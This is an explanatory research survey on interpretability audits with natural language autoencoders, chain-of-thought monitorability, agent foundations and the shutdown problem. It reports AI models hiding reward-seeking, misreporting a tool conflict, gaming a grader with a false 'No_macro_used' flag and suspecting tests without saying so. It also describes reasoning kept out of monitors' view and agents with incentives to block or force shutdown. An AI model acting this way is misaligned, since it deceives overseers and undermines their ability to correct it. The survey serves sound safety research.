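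An NLA can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. These references led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. With an oracle, the researchers would have had to suspect that Russian was involved before they could ask about it, and the question itself might have led the oracle to answer "Russian".

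In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis using SAE features also found the early answer.

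### Editing a description to change behaviour

A plausible description may have nothing to do with what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and had the reconstructor produce an activation from each version. They then added the difference to the model's real activation:

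h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

and α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number but could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token, odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour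 depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unvoiced awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually notice that a model suspects a test only when it writes this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicion that Opus 4.6 didn't write down. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe the activations there, and counted Opus as aware of the test in that response if a grading model found signs of awareness in any description.

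By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations on claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to affect its belief and watched whether the measure moved as expected:

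- They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was usually higher on the evaluations.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.
- They had Claude make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

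*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these tests show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That is weaker than showing that the model believes it is in a test. An activation might record that a question looks like an exam question even if the model has drawn no conclusion from the resemblance.

The percentages are not calibrated either, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. Sampling more tokens could raise the rate. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own written response. The written suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so random sampling mostly missed it, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't reveal it. The measure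 is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a test than for certifying that a model did not suspect it was being tested.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Auditing is a harder test of a method, because the auditor has to decide what to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues created a model organism for practising audits by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover the common cause of the odd behaviour, which is that the model uses what it learned about errors in reward models to exploit them.

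Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this job to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know of the original paper. Haklay and colleagues had found that an agent's memory of published results can be mistaken for skill. The researchers varied whether the agent could talk to the target, search its training data, or use an NLA or an SAE. They trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented study.

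Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the cause in 12–15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbaliser over the response, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination of tools. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. Agents in earlier work had succeeded with SAEs, but only with SAEs trained on the documents about the invented study.

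Succeeding about one time in seven is a real advance over almost never succeeding, but some of the conditions were favourable. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. The text from NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the model's habits but not the reason for them, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious way to choose between the layers. The researchers also extended the marking rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

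### Later auditing tests

Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive, but an existing one may be good enough. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports applying verbalisers, unchanged, to 12 fine-tuned models that were hiding a word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of the positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned one and used a verbaliser to describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of their models.

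In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closer to the ELK problem by using knowledge that nobody had planted. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently held information that it did not use when asked directly. But the researchers knew the right answers, and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer them far better from the text alone.

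Descriptions were less informative about why a model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing put a mark beside the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and beside a wrong option in the next one. They checked how well descriptions revealed whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

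The descriptions can also contain false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbaliser produced a description that mentioned a chronicle not named in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

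Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so it would not penalise a false claim about the model's reasons.

### Whether reconstruction avoids the human simulator

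The largest group of winning entries for the 2022 ELK prize rewarded a reporter for helping another AI, and an NLA closely resembles them. A human simulator should do badly under this reward. If the predictor represents that a photograph is in front of the camera and the description mentions only a diamond, the reconstructor lacks a fact it needs. People don't rate the descriptions, so the reward does not directly favour descriptions that people would find convincing.

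A verbaliser can still earn the reward while leaving the fact out. The reconstructor is itself a capable language model, so if a description covers the planned actions and the reassuring video in enough detail, the reconstructor might infer that the plan blocks the lens, just as the predictor did. It could then produce the right activation from a description that never mentions the photograph.

The verbaliser might also omit the fact because it has too little effect on the reconstruction. Suppose Agent N's knowledge that one experiment is worthless accounts for 0.1% of the variance in its activations. Leaving it out would lower the FVE from 0.700 to 0.699, and using the space to describe the text's style might raise the FVE by more. Consistent with this, Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs' scores on two tests rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving.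 They suggest that information useful to an auditor had been replaced by information more useful for reconstructing the activation.

The warm start can introduce human-like assumptions, because it trains the verbaliser to write what Claude imagines a model would be thinking about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They also warn that a model may hold some information in a form it cannot put into words. For example, it might be unable to describe a backdoor trigger that other techniques can detect. This is the ELK report's problem of mismatched concepts, and better reconstruction would not necessarily solve it.

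*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) criticises treating good reconstruction as a test of faithfulness when nothing in the objective enforces faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the difference was noisy, so the reconstructor is a poor check on any single claim. Rewarding reconstruction removes one strong reason for training to produce a human simulator. We don't yet know whether it produces a direct translator, because the audits used secrets that the experimenters already knew and could state in English.

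### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Much of what developers know about a model's intentions comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended watching this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. By December, UK AISI's tests of new models suggested otherwise. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

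According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

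OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that better text prediction leads to more unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

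If Agent N can decide to drop a failed experiment without writing about it, its activations may hold the only direct evidence of the decision. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could recover a simpler kind of unwritten reasoning. They made Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, then had a judge check whether the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer named a suitable technique. Any plausible technique counted, so a verbaliser could do well just by recognising the type of problem.

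A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token's activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made invented facts easier to detect, because the signs of fabrication extended over many tokens. But it made a secret word harder to find, because it diluted the clearest sign, which was at the start of the response.

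### Demonstrating misalignment and ruling it out

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned but cannot reliably rule out misalignment. The results with NLAs fit this view. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. Anyone could confirm the broken rule by reading the code, and the descriptions supplied a likely motive that researchers could then test. One well-supported finding like this could be enough to stop a deployment.

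Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent N+1 has a hidden objective, and that its audit never raises a false alarm but would find such an objective only 15% of the time, as the best agents did with the model organism. A clean result would lower the probability only to about 8.6%. Repeating the audit would lower it further only if the attempts could fail for different reasons. If signs of the objective appeared only at a layer the company did not read, every attempt would miss them.

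## How agents could reason about themselves and their successors

Auditors look for problems in a model that already exists, while researchers in agent foundations ask what one reasoner could know about another in advance, given only a description of how it makes decisions. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't answer this question because it treats the reasoner as outside the world it reasons about.

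### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is too small to hold a full model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can alter herself.

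Standard decision theory describes an agent like Alexei, who picks the action a with the highest f(a), where f gives the outcome of each action. The theory assumes the agent is not part of f. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is a precise version of this agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't appear in any of the worlds it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees which assume the true world is among those worlds no longer apply if the environment contains another AIXI.

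Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory deals with how she chooses. She takes only one action, and if she can predict which, it is unclear what "the result of the other action" means. The usual formula for a conditional probability gives 0/0.
- Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside her. They have to leave things out, and they have to include her.
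- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor, or becoming one, without losing sight of the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment deals with conflict inside the agent. A search for good solutions may turn up something that itself searches, with aims of its own. This is close to the inner alignment problem in machine learning.

*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey that mostly describes problems without solving them. Later work has tested some of its assumptions. The obvious repair to AIXI is to let it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses the repaired agent and proves some results in its favour and some against it.

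### A market in unproved sentences

An agent may know a program's code but not its output, because it hasn't had time to run the program. Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so anyone certain of the arithmetic should also be certain of the digit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) worked out how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to such facts before computing them.

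"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each logical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day a theorem prover publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

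Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

If the market charges 30 cents on each day n for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the digit, then sell another. It would collect 30 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. Its profits would grow without limit even though it never had more than one unsettled bet, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 30 cents. The price has to approach 10 cents, provided that the digits look random to every efficient strategy, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

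Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm lists the efficient traders and combines them into one, giving less weight to those later in the list. It then sets the prices for day n so that the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, which limits its total gains to a dollar. Suitable prices exist because the trader's trades change continuously with prices, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

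Many other properties follow from the same definition:

- The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices form a consistent probability distribution.
- If an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the theorem prover won't reach its proof for centuries.
- If a sentence states that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its price on day n approaches 80 cents. Traders can't tell on which side of 80 it will fall, so they can't profit from the paradox.
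- The market trusts its later prices. Roughly, P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) is at least p, so if it supposes that it will later give A a probability above 95%, it already gives A at least 95%.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that even a sentence the theorem prover can never prove can have a market price above zero, and that the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to a dollar. Suppose A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and the prover publishes "A or B". A trader who buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least a dollar, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

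Nearly all these guarantees describe what happens eventually, and nobody can compute when. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, a day by which the theorem's price would be above that threshold and stay there. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price had missed one of these deadlines. But no program can decide provability for a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". They offer it as an ideal for studying practical methods, not as something to run.

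### Löb's theorem

Self-trust is much harder for an agent that acts only on proofs. Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if P is provable, it is true. Anyone who trusts the system would accept this for every P, but the system can prove it only when it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of this. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

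The general theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose the system proves □P → P, and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original one does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system proves P. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The new axiom must therefore contradict the old ones, so the original system proves P.

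Löb's theorem can help two agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let P be "both copies cooperate". If P is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system FairBot uses, so □P → P is provable there. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable too, so both copies cooperate.

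Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that copies of a similar program cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a length limit, provided the limit is high enough. An earlier version of the argument assumed that the system could verify a proof with a second proof whose length grew only in proportion to the first's. The paper instead proves and uses a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length is polynomial in the first's.

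The same reasoning can also lead an agent into an obvious mistake. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a lower one. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's proof system therefore proves □P → P, and from that P, so the agent takes the $5.

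Thinking longer doesn't help, because a long enough search produces the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant admit they rigged the example slightly by making $10 the default. In a fairer version, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. They know of no satisfactory account of what would happen if an agent did something it can prove it won't do.

### Licensing a successor

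Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced tiling agents in 2013, in a draft announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves building very similar agents, which approve building others, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose a parent agent acts only when its formal system, T, proves the action safe. It is considering building a successor that also uses T and takes any action it can prove safe.

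1. The parent has to prove that if the successor takes an action b, then b is safe. It has to do this for every b the successor might consider.
2. It can't check the actions one at a time, because the successor is useful only if it thinks of things the parent has not. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call trust of this kind, without detailed prediction, Vingean reflection.
3. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes b only if T proves "b is safe".
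4. To conclude that b is safe, the parent needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves that b is safe.

The parent needs step 4 for every action, including dangerous ones. If T supplied it for a dangerous action, T would also prove that the action is safe, and nobody should rely on T. So the parent can't approve the successor in this way, even though the successor is as careful as the parent and may be safe. The LessWrong page *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

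One way around this is to give the parent a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true. The parent then has step 4 and can approve a successor that uses T. But the successor can't approve another agent that uses T, so each generation needs a weaker system than the one before, even though the agents are supposed to become more capable.

An agent that trusts its later versions without a reason has a different problem. For example, an agent that has to press a button, but can do so on any day, might do nothing each day because it trusts its later self to press it. It would then never press the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. The positive results they knew of in 2019 avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough.

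*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic procedure for approving updates, such as a test suite or a reward model, can decide correctly for all programs p and q whether to approve replacing p with q. The proof uses programs whose behaviour can depend on their own code. For example, a candidate could run the verifier on itself and misbehave only if approved. However, a company needs only a verifier that works for the designs it is willing to build.

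### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to develop new tiling theorems. It defines trust as a preference, where one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it never wants to change that property.

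Some safety measures probably don't tile, meaning that agents don't reliably pass them on to their successors. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisers, which avoid extreme actions by choosing at random from the best fraction f of a trusted set. If the estimated value of an action in that set is wrong by c on average, the value of the chosen action is overestimated by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1 and f = 1%, the limit is 10. But a quantiliser has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers too.

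The agents in *Understanding Trust* follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay, but an updateless agent would pay without rewriting itself.

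The first theorem covers an updateless agent that chooses all its future responses at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose to behave in the modified way without doing so. This result doesn't establish trust in the Vingean sense, because the agent has already predicted everything it will do.

Another theorem covers an agent that chooses each response separately and knows only the rule that its later choices will follow. This agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, but the proof needs strong assumptions: each modification changes only one response, the agent's separate choices do not work against one another, and the agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which action it would take. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your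 next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that this assumption comes close to violating the principle they want to respect, and they call their theorems mathematical sketches.

A more realistic version would let the agent be unsure what its own reasoning implies, as a logical inductor is. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything. Sam Eisenstat proposed a variant called Bayesian logical induction that removes one technical obstacle. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this variant, with some further conditions, will lead to a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

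### A world outside every hypothesis

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong when this assumption fails. For example, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often events occur.

The assumption is especially doubtful when the world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. Finding a class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem.

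Demski and Garrabrant described reflective oracles as a very general solution. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. But agents that use one need unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open, because nobody has found a general and natural class that includes its own learner.

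Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda instead uses infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. It gives a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, rather than a single probability for each outcome. The hypothesis can be true even if the learner has no idea what determines which distribution in the set applies, so the learner does not have to model another agent as complicated as itself.

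Kosoy and Pathak study this in robust bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines. In each round the learner picks an option x, an adversary picks any distribution P that the true hypothesis h allows for x, and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from P and collects a reward r(x, y). The guaranteed value of an option is its expected reward under the worst distribution allowed:

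v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E[r(x, y)].

If V is the highest guaranteed value of any option, the learner's regret after T rounds is

regret = T × V − expected total reward.

Suppose the true hypothesis allows option A an average payoff anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B an average payoff between 0.5 and 0.6. A guarantees 0.4 and B guarantees 0.5, so V is 0.5. A learner that averages 0.5 has no regret, even if A's payoff happened to be 0.9 throughout. This standard is modest, but a learner can meet it without predicting the adversary.

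Kosoy had already proved that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about √T. Ignoring constant factors, that is an average shortfall of 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Her proof did not limit the computation the learner needs. The 2026 paper proves that a learner can achieve the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time in a special case where rewards and constraints are linear and the options and outcomes form Euclidean balls. Several small extensions of this case are NP-hard, so they have no efficient general solution unless P = NP.

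*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning. The link to alignment is still mostly informal. Kosoy and Pathak imagine AI systems that learn to act for their users among many other agents, and they call their theorem a small step towards that. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward function from the start, whereas an AI system would have to find out what its users want.

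## Corrigibility, shared concepts and the dispute over agent foundations

Developers will probably make mistakes when they specify what an AI system should want, so they need to be able to correct it later. An agent with the wrong goal has an incentive to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes it or turns it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) whether anyone could design a capable agent without this incentive. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where much of agent foundations began.

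A corrigible agent in their sense should accept correction without manipulating its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure that any agents it builds are also corrigible.

### The shutdown problem

To study the question mathematically, Soares and colleagues simplified it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes its ordinary work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise does its ordinary work.

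Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it continues and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 7. If it can block the button and doing so reduces its utility by 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it blocks it. Making shutdown more attractive only reverses the problem. If shutdown gives 16, the agent expects 13 from waiting, but gets 15 from making sure the button is pressed, even with the same reduction of 1. An agent that can't reach the button might then do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

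Penalising the agent for interfering with the button doesn't remove its motive, because the agent still gains by finding a method the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

A better idea is to make the two outcomes equally valuable. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is somehow indifferent to the explosion. In the example with the button, adding 6 to the value of shutdown makes both outcomes worth 10, and the agent will no longer pay to change the chance of a press. A fixed bonus would fail if the agent won a lottery and suddenly had more to gain by continuing, so Soares and colleagues recalculate it for each action the agent considers:

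bonus = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where E is the expected value given that action.

Unfortunately, this also removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when the button is pressed would lower its utility by 0.01. If it leaves this feature out, a press would stop the agent but not the machines, and the result would score −100 under U_S instead of 4. But the bonus would rise from 5.99 to 110, so the agent would still expect a utility of 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Including the feature would give it 9.99 either way, so it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however bad the result.

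The bonus can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10, so the bonus would also give it 10 when the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands.

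Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about consequences might stop the agent from building the arm. They expected the machines without off switches to be harder to fix, because the utility added to make the agent indifferent to a press also compensates it for the damage those machines would do. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference works if the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and anything it has built, and if the agent loses no utility by being cautious. These conditions assume much of what the designers wanted the agent to ensure.

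It is also unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machines at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Later proposals

Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent tries to do what is best for a person without knowing what that is. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Going ahead regardless is worth 0 on average, while letting her switch the agent off when the plan is bad is worth 5, so the agent doesn't disable the switch.

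*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the agent in this game already tries to maximise a person's utility, and that getting an agent to do so is a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that programmers could also make a mistake in how the agent learns what people want. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

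*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. Every action has an extra component that records whether the AI shuts down. One condition is that preferences about shutdown and about everything else must not depend on each other. The AI in this game also aims to satisfy human preferences from the start, so the same objection applies.

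The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* can modify any goal. The paper reports that it meets four of the five conditions set by Soares and colleagues, and that an extension addresses the fifth, which concerns building other agents. But a developer would still have to train a model that pursues the modified goal, which is the inner alignment problem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. His agent prefers a better outcome to a worse one if it runs for the same length of time in both, but has no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. This differs from indifference because an agent that is indifferent between a long run and a short run will choose the long one if someone improves it slightly. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so nobody has to keep the values of the two runs exactly equal.

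With some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions change the chances of running for longer. If blocking the button loses the agent 1 point, it would get 9 points instead of 10 if it runs for a long time, and 3 instead of 4 if it runs for a short time. Blocking leaves it worse off either way, so it doesn't block. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents that move around grids to behave roughly this way, but a large model might not learn the same pattern or keep to it in unfamiliar situations.

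Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever try to cause its own shutdown. Thornley wants an agent that never does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) goes further and considers an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

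### When two agents must share a concept

A corrigible agent also has to understand "shut down" the way its programmers do. The ELK report described a similar difficulty: a predictor's internal variables might not match human concepts such as "diamond". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model.

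They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent, A, is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once A is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out A, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

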